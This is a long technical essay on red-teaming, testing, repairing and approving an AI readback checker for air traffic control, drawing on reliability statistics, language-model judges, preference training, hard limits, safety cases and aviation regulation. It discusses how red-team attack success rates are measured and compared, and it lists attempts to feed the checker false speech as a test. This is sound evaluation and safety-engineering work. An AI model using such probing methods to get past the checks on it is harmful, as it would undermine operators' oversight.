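After 300 clean trials, the team can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, a estimate known as the rule of three. If the rate were higher, at least 95 percent of 300-trial runs would include a failure. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

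The rule also applies to hours of operation. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without failing. That is 342,000 years for one copy running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand copies.

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers can't easily avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

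Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because it would appear so rarely.

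Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a person should believe after seeing a program run without failure. They show that someone who began with no opinion should put the probability of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*),

where *t*₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and only a 10 percent chance of running for another 9,000. Someone who wants to claim a million hours after a test of 1,000 must already have had strong reasons to believe it. A simple design or a good record with similar products can provide such reasons, but Littlewood and Strigini find that these usually support only modest claims.

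### How far testing can go

Faster computers can now run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that this has helped but has shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right. The readback checker could process years of radio recordings in days, but someone would still have to establish what each pilot said.

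The review also objects to how others have used the original argument. Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults. Others reason that since nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, regulators are right to certify software by checking how its developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty remains even if nobody puts a number on it, and that following good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable product. They add that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and deny having set a universal one.

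Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that claims about failure rates are never certain and should therefore include a level of confidence. Both positions are compatible with the 1993 papers. Testing cannot establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but it can support a weaker claim, which may be enough for a tool that only advises.

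The team might want to show that the readback checker misses fewer than 1 percent of wrong readbacks. At the rate assumed earlier, 0.6 wrong readbacks an hour, collecting 300 of them would take about 500 hours of recordings, and collecting 300 condition errors would take about 5,000. People would have to find the errors by listening, because the checker would leave out the ones it misses. If the checker then caught all 300, the 1 percent limit would apply only to that version, in that kind of traffic. The team would have to start the count again after any change to the software.

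### Why red-team results are not failure rates

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and drawn at random from real use, and red-team trials are neither. The earlier test plan includes 200 readbacks that controllers and pilots wrote to make the checker fail. If the checker caught them all, the rule would seem to give a limit of 1.5 percent. But the team may not have thought of a pilot speaking through an oxygen mask, and the checker could miss every such readback and still catch all 200. Similarly, 300 versions of one recording, each with slightly different static, would not count as 300 independent trials, because a checker that handles one version correctly will probably handle most of the others too.

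A count of failures is just as hard to interpret. If the checker missed 60 of the 200, the team could not conclude that it misses 30 percent of wrong readbacks in service, because they chose difficult ones for the test. They also could not compare this figure directly with another product's result from a different set of tests.

Researchers who test whether AI models can be made to produce harmful answers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are unsound, like comparing patients' three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. The rate depends on which attacks the testers chose, how they combined repeated attempts and how they decided what counted as success.

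The number of attempts alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model answers a particular question wrongly once in every 20 runs. A team that asks once has a 5 percent chance of seeing the failure. A team that asks ten times and counts any wrong answer has a 40 percent chance, so it will still probably miss the failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the results of a few runs on many prompts to predict which of the prompts with no failures so far deserve more runs. This makes the search more efficient, but the failures it finds are even less like a random sample.

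The team therefore needs another kind of test to estimate a rate. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) assigns red-teaming to identifying failures and field testing to measuring how common they are in regular use. For the readback checker, the team could estimate the rate from a random sample of recorded traffic before anyone relies on the tool. Engineers can also estimate it by simulation if they know how likely each disturbance is. If the red team finds that the checker misses altitudes spoken through an oxygen mask, but the checker catches all 300 wrong readbacks in a random sample, both results can be correct, because few pilots in the sample may have been wearing masks.

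### Estimating what nobody has seen

A team may also want to know how likely it is to meet a new kind of failure. Ecologists face a similar problem when they want the probability that the next animal they record will belong to a new species. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains the usual answer, the Good-Turing estimate, which is the share of observations that belong to a type seen exactly once.

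Suppose the team replays 400 short, randomly chosen sessions of recorded traffic through the readback checker, and 12 types of failure appear once each. The estimated probability that the next session will show a new type is

12 ÷ 400 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

This is because any of the 400 sessions could have come last. The last session would have shown a new type of failure only if that type appeared in none of the other 399, which is true of exactly 12 sessions. Types that appeared more than once don't add to the estimate, however serious they are.

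The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The sessions are independent and come from the same kind of traffic that the checker will meet in service.
- Each session gets one label, either a type of failure or "no failure".
- The team decides in advance what counts as a separate type. If it later merges four of the rare types into others, the estimate falls to 2 percent, although the checker has not changed.
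- The developer does not alter the checker between sessions.

Even when all of these hold, 400 sessions leave considerable uncertainty. The general error guarantee reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a term of √(ln(4 ÷ *γ*) ÷ *N*), where *N* is the number of sessions and *γ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 400 sessions and a 5 percent chance of being wrong, this term alone is about 0.10, more than three times the 3 percent estimate. The real error will often be smaller, but the team cannot treat the estimate as a firm upper limit.

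A team that recalculates the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough is also likely to stop after a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) propose an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks it.

In this method, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that at least, say, 3 percent of sessions would still show a new type. Each session without a new type earns the gambler a little, and each new type costs a lot. If the claim is true, the bets are not profitable on average, so a large gain is evidence against it. For 95 percent confidence, the gambler must multiply the stake by 20. In the simplest version, where the gambler bets as much as possible and no new type appears, each session multiplies the money by 1.03. Reaching 20 times the stake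 takes 102 sessions, close to the 100 given by the rule of three. In the actual method, the bets are spread because new types do appear and become rarer as testing continues.

Li and colleagues tried their method on records of AI agents writing software, where it gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. They also extended it to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way. This extension does not help much with expert sessions, because nobody knows the probability that a controller will think of a particular case.

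For expert sessions, the same reasoning gives at most the chance that another session of the same kind will find something new. That can help the team decide when to stop, but only if there are enough sessions. The stopping rule suggested earlier for the readback checker requires three sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. If each session had a 37 percent chance of finding one, three in a row would still find none about a quarter of the time. Meeting the rule is a reasonable sign that the search has slowed down, but weak evidence that little remains to be found.

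### When experts and model judges disagree

All these calculations depend on someone deciding whether a trial failed and how badly. Chang and colleagues used kappa to measure how consistently their five annotators made these judgments. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 for whether a readback was correct and 0.86 for its risk level.

The 40 controllers in the survey agreed much less about what the risk levels should be:

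| Readback error | Low | High | Critical | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical value wrong or missing | 5% | 2.5% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Less critical value wrong | 5% | 45% | 35% | 15% |
| Execution condition omitted | 5% | 50% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| Several critical errors | 5% | 0% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

The benchmark rates an omitted condition as high risk, but 45 percent of the controllers rated it higher. A model that rated the omission critical would agree with many controllers and still lose a point. The annotators agreed strongly, which shows that people can apply the benchmark's categories consistently, but not that the categories are right.

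Some of this disagreement may arise because the question leaves controllers to imagine different situations. One may picture an empty sector and another a crossing aircraft 1,000 feet below. The red team can reduce the problem by stating the traffic, the weather and what happens next, then having at least two experts rate the failure separately before they discuss it. If they still disagree, the report should give each rating and the reasons for it rather than an average, which would hide that one expert saw a route to a collision. The team should use the most serious rating until new evidence settles the matter.

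Many teams now use language models as judges because experts cannot read thousands of outputs. These judges can be consistently harsher or more lenient than people. GPT-5.5, for example, was harsher than the human expert in the San Francisco experiment.

Small error rates in a judge can also overwhelm a rare failure. Suppose the readback checker really fails in 10 of 1,000 trials. A judge that detects 90 percent of failures and wrongly reports 5 percent of the sound trials would report about 59, or 5.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If the team knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

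true rate = (reported rate − false-report rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-report rate).

With the right figures, this gives 1 percent. But if the team believes the false-report rate is 4 percent when it is actually 5, it gets about 2.2 percent, more than twice the true rate.

Missed failures make a clean run less convincing. If a judge detects only 70 percent of failures, 300 trials with none reported support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 ÷ (300 × 0.7), or 1.4 percent, instead of 1 percent. This correction assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss any failure. A judge built on the same language model as the checker may misinterpret the same phrases, so it could miss the failures the team needs to find.

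Experts should therefore check a random sample of the trials the judge passed, as well as the failures it reported. Li and colleagues show how to combine a cheap judge with a smaller number of reliable labels without losing the statistical guarantee. For the readback checker, controllers could review every reported altitude failure and a random tenth of the trials the judge passed, listening to the original audio instead of reading the transcript the judge used.

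## Repairing the system and checking the repair

Once experts have confirmed a failure, the developer's engineers reproduce it, find the cause, choose a remedy, test it and record the result. They may be tempted to skip a step when the fix looks obvious. For example, if the readback checker accepts a wrong altitude, an engineer could eliminate the error by adding that recording to the training data, without learning why it happened or whether the checker still accepts similar incorrect readbacks.

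### Finding the cause

In the invented RIVER example, the pilot reads back the callsign and altitude but leaves out "after passing RIVER", and the checker gives no warning. The engineers replay the same audio 20 times through the same version of the software, and the checker misses the omission 17 times. If they had replayed it only once, the checker might have caught the omission, and they could have mistaken the fault for a one-off.

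The team then judges how urgent the finding is, first by severity class and then by exposure, as it did when ranking the hazards. It groups findings that probably share a cause, since one repair may fix them all. If a severe failure affects equipment already in use, the operator needs a temporary measure at once, such as switching the function off, and the team can look for the cause afterwards.

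| Possible cause | How to test for it | What the engineers might find in the readback checker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Try many similar cases and count how often such cases appear in the training data | The model misses most omitted conditions and has seen few examples of them |
| Input handling | Replace the audio with a correct transcript | The speech recogniser added the missing words because they usually occur there |
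| Instructions | Change one line of the prompt and run the case again | A line about accepting shortened readbacks makes the model accept missing conditions |
| Interface | Compare the software's log with a recording of the screen | The checker gave a warning, but another window covered it |
| Procedure | Watch controllers and pilots at work | Controllers give the condition in a separate transmission, which the checker never compares with the readback |

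The checker still misses the omission when it receives a correct transcript, so the recogniser is not the main cause. The log contains no warning, so the display is not at fault. Removing the line about shortened readbacks helps in a few cases. The engineers then find that only 40 of the model's 10,000 training examples contain an omitted condition, so the failure has at least two causes.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes repairs to an agent called Hawk and the retest that followed. In January 2025, instructors watched Hawk handle three half-hour exercises, and an assessor graded it unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The report on coordination cited three cases of aircraft failing to reach the level agreed with the next sector. The developers made Hawk give these levels more priority. In the August retest, every aircraft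 reached its agreed level, and Hawk passed everything except safety.

Hawk follows rules that people wrote, so its developers could find the relevant ones and change them. The safety problem may be harder to repair. The assessor noted that Hawk had kept all aircraft apart but had failed six times to ensure that they would stay apart if, for example, a pilot responded late. This problem concerns how Hawk plans in general, and it may not come from any single rule.

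### Choosing a remedy

The table starts with remedies that work even if the model keeps making the same mistake, followed by those that depend more on the model behaving better. Warning the user comes last because it leaves the fault in place and relies on people to catch it.

| Remedy | For the missing condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function | The checker stops checking conditional instructions and shows controllers that it has not checked them | Controllers lose whatever help it gave |
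| Enforce a hard limit outside the model | Ordinary software warns if the instruction contains "after passing" and the readback does not | It covers only the phrases that programmers listed |
| Narrow the operational design domain | Controllers use the checker only in sectors where conditional instructions are rare | Someone has to notice when traffic no longer fits the description |
| Add an independent check | A second program, built differently, compares the same transcripts | Both programs may make the same mistake |
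| Retrain the model | Engineers add thousands of examples with missing conditions | The model may learn the examples without the general lesson |
| Change the prompt | A new line tells the model that a missing condition is an error | The model may not follow it |
| Warn the user | Training tells controllers that the checker misses conditions | They have to remember this when they are busiest |

For a failure that could lead to a collision, the team should start with the strongest remedy and move to a weaker one only if it can explain why the stronger one is impractical. It can also combine several remedies.

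The value of a second check depends on how independent its errors are from the model's. Suppose the model and a second program each miss 10 percent of omitted conditions. Both will miss 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but the full 10 percent if they fail on the same omissions, in which case the second program adds nothing. The team therefore has to measure how often they fail together. Two language models trained on similar text are a poor choice because they are likely to miss the same omissions.

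### Training on expert judgement

Remedies aimed at a model's judgement try to change which answers it prefers. In the usual method, experts compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this by first training a separate model to predict the experts' choices. Direct preference optimisation skips that model and minimises

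loss = −ln *σ*(*β* × [ln(*w*₁ ÷ *w*₀) − ln(*l*₁ ÷ *l*₀)])

for each pair. Here *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the probabilities of the preferred answer before and after training, *l*₀ and *l*₁ are those of the rejected answer, *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model moves from its old behaviour.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss still falls, even though the model now gives the pilots' preferred answer less often. Engineers therefore need to read what the model writes after training. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in general safety training. Preference training alone made answers safer but worse written, while training a model to imitate safe answers kept them fluent but improved safety only a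 little. Combining the two methods made answers both fluent and safe.

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AviationLLM*, tried preference training on aviation theory. They paired 9,740 answers prepared under expert guidance with weaker answers from an untrained model. Aviation training experts then rated 100 answers from each version of the resulting system:

| Version | Accuracy out of 5 |
|---|---|
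| Trained to imitate good answers | 4.38 |
| Trained on preferences | 4.43 |
| Imitation, with relevant documents supplied | 4.56 |
| Preferences, with relevant documents supplied | 4.83 |

The 0.05-point gain from preferences alone could easily be chance. Supplying the documents helped more, and when rules change, the operator can replace a page without retraining the model. However, the questions tested knowledge, so the results don't show whether a model would stick to a safe decision when a captain objects.

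Expert preferences can still capture things that are hard to write down. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a hand-written formula for scoring manoeuvres matched a human annotator's preferences on only 60.7 percent of pairs, excluding ties. A controller trained on human preferences flew a difficult loop in simulation and on real hardware. But this was one kind of manoeuvre, and the annotator was not judging safety.

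A model can also overfit to its training pairs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that safety training still suffers from "severe overfitting", and link it to models understanding one answer in a pair better than the other. In training pairs about pilots' decisions, engineers should at least vary which option sounds cautious, as testers should in their scenarios.

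### Written duties and hard limits

A duty rule tells a model what it must do whatever the expected benefit, for example "never recommend take-off with ice on the wings". Engineers can put such rules in the prompt or use them in training, by having the model criticise its own answers against the rules and learn from the corrected versions. Evidence from aviation is scarce. The closest comes from Chang and colleagues, who added written air traffic rules, worked examples or both to the prompts of four models:

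| Added to the prompt | Geometric score for understanding instructions | Dangerous downgrade rate for readbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.319 | 0.191 |
| Rules | 0.421 | 0.086 |
| Examples | 0.638 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.598 | 0.054 |

Examples improved the models' understanding of instructions more than rules did, but rules were better at preventing downgrades. However, the rules for the readback task defined the risk levels, so the models received part of the marking scheme. The experiment also didn't test whether a model still follows a rule when somebody argues with the model.

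A hard limit doesn't rely on the model to obey. Separate software examines each action the model proposes and blocks any that break a rule. De Morais and colleagues suggest "never intentionally degrade critical flight systems" as one such rule. A program cannot apply that sentence directly, so engineers have to translate it into something like

always: if severe weather is within 80 miles ahead, do not switch off the weather radar.

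Temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, lets a program check this limit at every moment. The limit holds even if a crew member's arguments have changed the model's answer. However, the program needs reliable weather information, and the limit needs exceptions, because a checklist for an electrical fire may require the crew to switch equipment off. The check also works best on commands. If the model only gives advice in ordinary language, the software must first interpret it, and if another language model does the interpreting, the limit again depends on a model working correctly.

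Experts may also forget to write a rule. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) therefore derives rules about runway collisions from 300 reports of accidents and incidents and from records of routine airport traffic. AI models convert both into simple statements, such as which aircraft is landing on which runway. A logic program then searches for rules that apply to the dangerous cases but not the routine ones. One of the 15 resulting rules identifies a collision risk when one aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing, and an expert can read this rule and object to it.

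In a test on 44 dangerous and 44 safe cases, the rules identified 39 of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score was 94.0 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for rules that GPT-4o wrote from the reports without the logic program. Wang and colleagues also prove that, before a final pruning step, the rules fit every example the system has kept. The proof doesn't cover the examples that the system discards because they conflict with those it has already accepted.

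A red team would worry about the pruning step, which deletes any rule that explains less than a fifth as many cases as the most widely applicable rule, on the grounds that such rules often come from errors in the data. Some could describe rare but real hazards, so experts should review the deleted rules too. The rules also contain no times or speeds, and can use only the 13 kinds of statement that experts chose in advance. The researchers tested the rules on situations that people had described by hand, and did not use them to restrain a working model. A live system would have to get the same facts from radar and radio data, which contain errors.

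### Did retraining teach judgement?

The best evidence on retraining for air traffic control also comes from Chang and colleagues. Ordinary training penalises a model equally for every wrong word in its answer. They instead minimised a weighted average,

loss = Σ *αᵢℓᵢ* ÷ Σ *αᵢ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the penalty for word *i*, and the weight *αᵢ* is highest for altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways.

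For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the geometric score rose from 0.109 without training to 0.515 with ordinary training and 0.686 with weighted training. The model recovered everything from 40 percent of instructions after ordinary training and 58 percent after weighted training. Weighted training made three passes through the data and ordinary training made two, so the extra pass may explain part of the difference. A better prompt alone had raised the geometric score to 0.489, almost as much as ordinary training.

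Weighted training improved the recovery of headings most, from 20.8 to 67.7 percent. Untrained models often kept the right number but put it under the wrong label, so some of this gain may come from learning the test's labels.

The researchers used a similar method to train three models to rate the risk of faulty readbacks:

| Model | Correct risk level, before and after | Downgrade rate, before and after |
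|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0%, 93.0% | 0.240, 0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2%, 90.6% | 0.157, 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4%, 93.6% | 0.031, 0.080 |

Llama's accuracy improved most, but its dangerous downgrades more than doubled. Before training, it rarely underrated an error because it overrated so many. Training removed most of the overrating, which would spare controllers many exaggerated warnings, but it also made the model underrate more errors. Most of the two Qwen models' remaining mistakes were downgrades (60 of 70 for the smaller model and 83 of 94 for the larger).

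At least one of the Llama figures must be wrong. Every downgrade is an incorrect risk level, so a model that is right 93.6 percent of the time cannot downgrade 8 percent of the time. The benchmark's separate measure of downgrade size is consistent with the 8 percent figure, so the accuracy figure is more likely to be wrong.

The results are good evidence that the models learned the test's categories. Each of the ten readback types in the test has a fixed risk level, and the 2,853 training examples use the same scheme. A model that recognises an omitted condition can therefore answer "high risk" without taking into account where any other aircraft is. After training, the models scored between 0.89 and 0.93 for naming the type of error, close to their scores for risk, as expected if they were looking up the risk level from the type.

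The benchmark doesn't describe the traffic, so it cannot test whether a model would adjust its rating to the situation. A red team could add descriptions of the traffic and include kinds of error that weren't in the training data, such as a pilot adding a condition that the controller never gave.

### Testing the repair

If the retrained checker catches the missing "after passing RIVER" in all 20 replays, it may have learned only that RIVER matters. The team should vary the replays one feature at a time, changing the name of the point, the wording, the position of the condition in the sentence, the voice or the noise. The tests should also include correct readbacks of conditional instructions, to check for false warnings.

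The team also needs test cases written by experts who did not work on the original finding, and the developers should not see these cases or train on them. If the checker catches all 60 omissions in these cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5 percent on its miss rate for similar cases, but not for real traffic.

A held-back set becomes less useful each time developers learn from it. Hawk's assessment exercises were hidden from its developers, as they are from trainee controllers, but the developers received detailed reports on how Hawk had handled them. The paper does not mention new exercises for the August retest, so some of the improvement may be specific to the original three. Wan and colleagues had a related problem in a separate comparison by an AI judge, because they drew the questions from the same dataset they used for training. After a team explains a held-back failure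 to the developers, it should move that case to the regression tests and ask the experts for a new one.

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that worked before. They should include every earlier finding, and engineers should compare the results case by case. An update that raises passes from 150 to 170 out of 200 may have repaired 35 cases and broken 15, and one of those 15 could be a missed altitude. If the model's output varies, the team also has to repeat the most serious cases. If a failure occurs in one run out of 20 on average, the team needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

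### Which updates reopen the exercise

Before the first update, the developer and operator should agree on how much testing each kind of change requires. For the readback checker, the head of safety at the air traffic service could decide which row of this invented table applies, because the developer would have a reason to call every change minor.

| Change | Testing required |
|---|---|
| Appearance or position of a warning | Interface tests with controllers |
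| New phrase in a hard limit | All regression tests, plus new variants of that phrase |
| Change to the prompt | All regression tests and a new held-back set |
| Retrained or replaced language model or speech recogniser | The whole exercise |
| New airspace, language or type of traffic | A new hazard analysis, then the whole exercise for the added conditions |

Some updates happen without the developer's knowledge. Chang and colleagues warn that commercial services may use the same model name for different versions over time, and the outputs they received did not identify a fixed version. A developer that rents a model should insist on a fixed version or run its own copy. Replaying the same 50 cases every morning would also help detect unannounced changes, and the team should treat a changed model as a new one.

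### Repairing the missed condition

The hypothetical team addresses the omitted "after passing RIVER" with a hard limit. Ordinary software searches each instruction for 14 phrases that introduce a condition. If it finds one, it warns when the readback omits that phrase or the name that follows it. The engineers leave the language model unchanged for now, because retraining it would require repeating the whole exercise.

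The repaired checker catches 58 of the 60 omissions in the held-back set. It misses one because the controller said "once you're by RIVER", which is not among the 14 phrases. Adding that phrase fixes the problem. It misses the other because the recogniser inserted the missing condition into the pilot's transcript, and no rule that uses only the transcript can detect that.

The limit also gives false warnings for 9 of 300 correct readbacks, mostly when pilots said "RIVER, then descend". If 12 of the 120 readbacks an hour contain a condition, that adds about 0.36 false warnings an hour, and the test plan allows one. The engineers add the pilots' wording as an accepted alternative and test again.

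The regression tests then show that some warnings take 2.6 seconds to appear during a burst of transmissions, longer than the required 2 seconds. This happens because the new software waits for the language model to finish. The engineers change the system to run both at the same time, which cuts the delay to 1.7 seconds, and repeat all the regression tests.

The team records the original audio, the software versions, the causes, the remedies it rejected and the results of each retest. It closes the finding about the missing condition but opens another for the words the recogniser inserted. Until the engineers solve that problem, the display marks every conditional instruction as "condition not checked" unless the software has found an error, and the controller has to listen for the condition.

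## Using the results to approve, limit or stop deployment

The repaired readback checker passes most of its tests, but one finding remains open because the speech recogniser sometimes inserts words that the pilot never said. In aviation, the decision whether to let controllers use the checker anyway usually rests on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

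### What red-team evidence can support

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for or against each. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and red teams are good at finding them. One recording in which the checker accepts a wrong altitude disproves the claim that it warns of every wrong altitude. Other defeaters show that accurate evidence doesn't support a claim. For example, the software's log may correctly record a warning, but if another window covered the warning, the log doesn't support the claim that the controller saw it.

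When the team finds nothing, the support this gives a claim depends on how likely the team was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30 percent chance that the checker has a serious fault in handling similar call signs. If the team would find such a fault 80 percent of the time but finds none, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.08, or 8 percent.

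If the team would find it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 26 percent. Engineers can estimate the team's ability by planting known faults in a copy of the software and counting how many the team finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so this method probably overestimates the team's ability.

Red-teaming that finds no failures can support a claim about a known hazard. It cannot establish a failure rate because experts choose the test cases, so the safety case needs other evidence for that rate.

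### A safety case for the readback checker

The main claim in this invented case is that, in the sectors where the checker is approved, controllers who use it leave no more readback errors of any type uncorrected than controllers who don't. Six smaller claims support this one.

| Claim | Red-team results that bear on it | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The checker warns of wrong altitudes, headings and other values | Errors written by controllers and pilots; a single miss counts against the claim | A random sample of recorded traffic, to estimate the rate |
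| Controllers see warnings in time to act | Cases in which a window hid a warning or a burst of transmissions delayed it | Measurements of how quickly controllers respond at work |
| The display shows when the checker cannot check something | Sessions with a failed audio feed or two people transmitting at once | Engineers' tests of every input that can fail |
| Controllers listen as carefully as before | Simulator sessions with planted missing warnings | The same errors played to controllers without the checker |
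| An attacker cannot easily use the checker to cause harm | Attempts to feed it false speech or alter its software | A review of who can reach the software and its suppliers |
| Staff notice if the checker gets worse | An unannounced change to a test copy, to see whether anyone detects it | Monitoring records from service |

After the repair, the developer no longer claims that the checker reliably detects missing conditions. Instead, the display marks conditional instructions as "condition not checked", so safety depends on the controller seeing the mark and listening. With 12 conditional instructions an hour, the mark would appear about once every five minutes, and controllers might soon stop noticing it.

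The earlier simulator sessions can't settle this because they used a version without the mark. The team has to repeat them with the mark before the fourth claim has any support.

### What the rules ask in late 2026

Regulators in Europe and the United States are still working out how to approve AI in aviation. None of the main documents appears to require an independent red team for an aviation product, though some call for closely related testing.

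| Document | Status | Adversarial testing | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposal of November 2025 | Robustness testing; EASA's summary does not mention red-teaming | The developer, with an authority reviewing the evidence |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Plan of 2024, not binding | Not required | Not specified |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard for machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324) | Draft in 2025 | Verification of the learned model, with no separate red team | The developer |
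| EU AI Act, as it applies to aviation | In force, but acts through aviation rules | Resilience to errors and attacks, with no red team named | The developer |

EASA wrote Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each branch of aviation. EASA's paper for a conference in September 2026 lists the first notice among the agency's recent work, but not the second.

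The same paper suggests questions that authorities can ask developers, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what may need independent assessment. A red-team report would help answer the first question, and an outside team could provide the independent assessment. But a developer could also answer with its own robustness tests.

In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a longer version of its concept paper, and comments closed on 12 August. The draft, which is guidance rather than law, also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, where nobody could catch a wrong output.

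In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for the agency's own work, so it sets no test for developers to pass. The FAA does not appear to have since issued a policy requiring adversarial testing of AI. It does have security processes for conventional systems. In *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the FAA's processes for certifying aircraft and authorising ground systems align with all the key practices GAO identified for reducing cybersecurity risks. Those processes could cover an attack on the checker's network connection, but they were not designed to find speech-recognition errors, such as a model getting the word "four" wrong.

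The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard would give developers a recognised process for specifying, training and verifying a learned component. It was still a draft in the standards bodies' 2025 presentation, and EASA's September paper does not mention a published version. Even a finished standard is normally voluntary until a regulator accepts it as a way to comply.

Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation products only indirectly, through the European Commission's aviation rules. The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. In July 2026 the European Union added this instruction to seven more articles of its main aviation regulation. Under the change, aviation authorities keep their existing powers to approve products and enforce the rules. The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom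 over how closely the aviation rules follow the Act.

The readback checker would probably count as a safety component, because the amended definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A tool used only to improve efficiency would not count unless its failure would endanger people.

Two of the EU AI Act's requirements matter most to a red team, and both are in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 9*. Developers must test a high-risk system before it enters service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act does not supply the thresholds, so a developer could set lenient ones unless the aviation rules prevent it.

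The robustness requirement in the European Commission's *Article 15* covers faults in the environment as well as attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. A developer could hardly show resilience to such inputs without testing some, but its own staff could run the tests.

The Act does explicitly require adversarial testing from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. If the readback checker used such a model, its provider would have tested it for large-scale dangers. Those tests would reveal little about whether the model detects that a readback omits "after passing RIVER".

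### Possible decisions and their criteria

Deciding to deploy a system includes deciding how much authority it gets and how widely people use it. A system that passes one test need not go straight into full use. The air traffic service can begin with shadow operation, in which the checker processes live radio but controllers don't see its output.

These criteria for the readback checker are invented. The service would fix them before testing.

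| Decision | What it permits | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No use with live traffic | A confirmed failure would leave controllers worse off than without the checker, and no limit on its use prevents this |
| Shadow operation | The checker runs on live audio, but controllers see nothing | An outside engineer confirms that it cannot affect operational equipment |
| Advisory use only | Controllers may see warnings but remain responsible for every readback | This limit applies at every later stage unless a new safety case supports removing it |
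| Limited area | Advisory use in four sectors | In a random sample, the miss rate for wrong values is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence; there is no more than one false warning an hour; and simulator tests rule out a rise of 5 percentage points or more in uncorrected errors of any type |
| Full use | Advisory use in all the sectors for which the developer designed it | Six months in the limited area with the miss rate still below 1 percent and no unresolved severe finding |

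An "advisory use only" approval has to restrict the organisation as well as the software. Managers might use the checker to justify fewer staff or more traffic per controller. Either change would leave less human attention than the safety case assumes, so the approval should forbid both.

The developer must rule out an increase in uncorrected errors above the 5-point limit. If the criterion required only that the test show no clear increase, a small test would pass most easily, because it rarely shows anything clearly. If controllers miss 20 percent of condition errors with or without the checker, the team would need about 800 planted errors with it and 800 without it to have an 80 percent chance of meeting the criterion. With a 10-point limit, about 200 of each would be enough. A service that can't run the larger test should state openly that it is using the wider limit and start in sectors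 with few conditional instructions.

Shadow operation can supply the random sample. Ten sectors running 12 hours a day would produce the 500 hours of traffic needed for 300 wrong readbacks in just over four days. But people would have to listen to 60,000 readbacks to find the wrong ones, which would take about 170 hours at ten seconds each. The service should spread the sample over several months, because four days might include no storms and few unfamiliar airlines.

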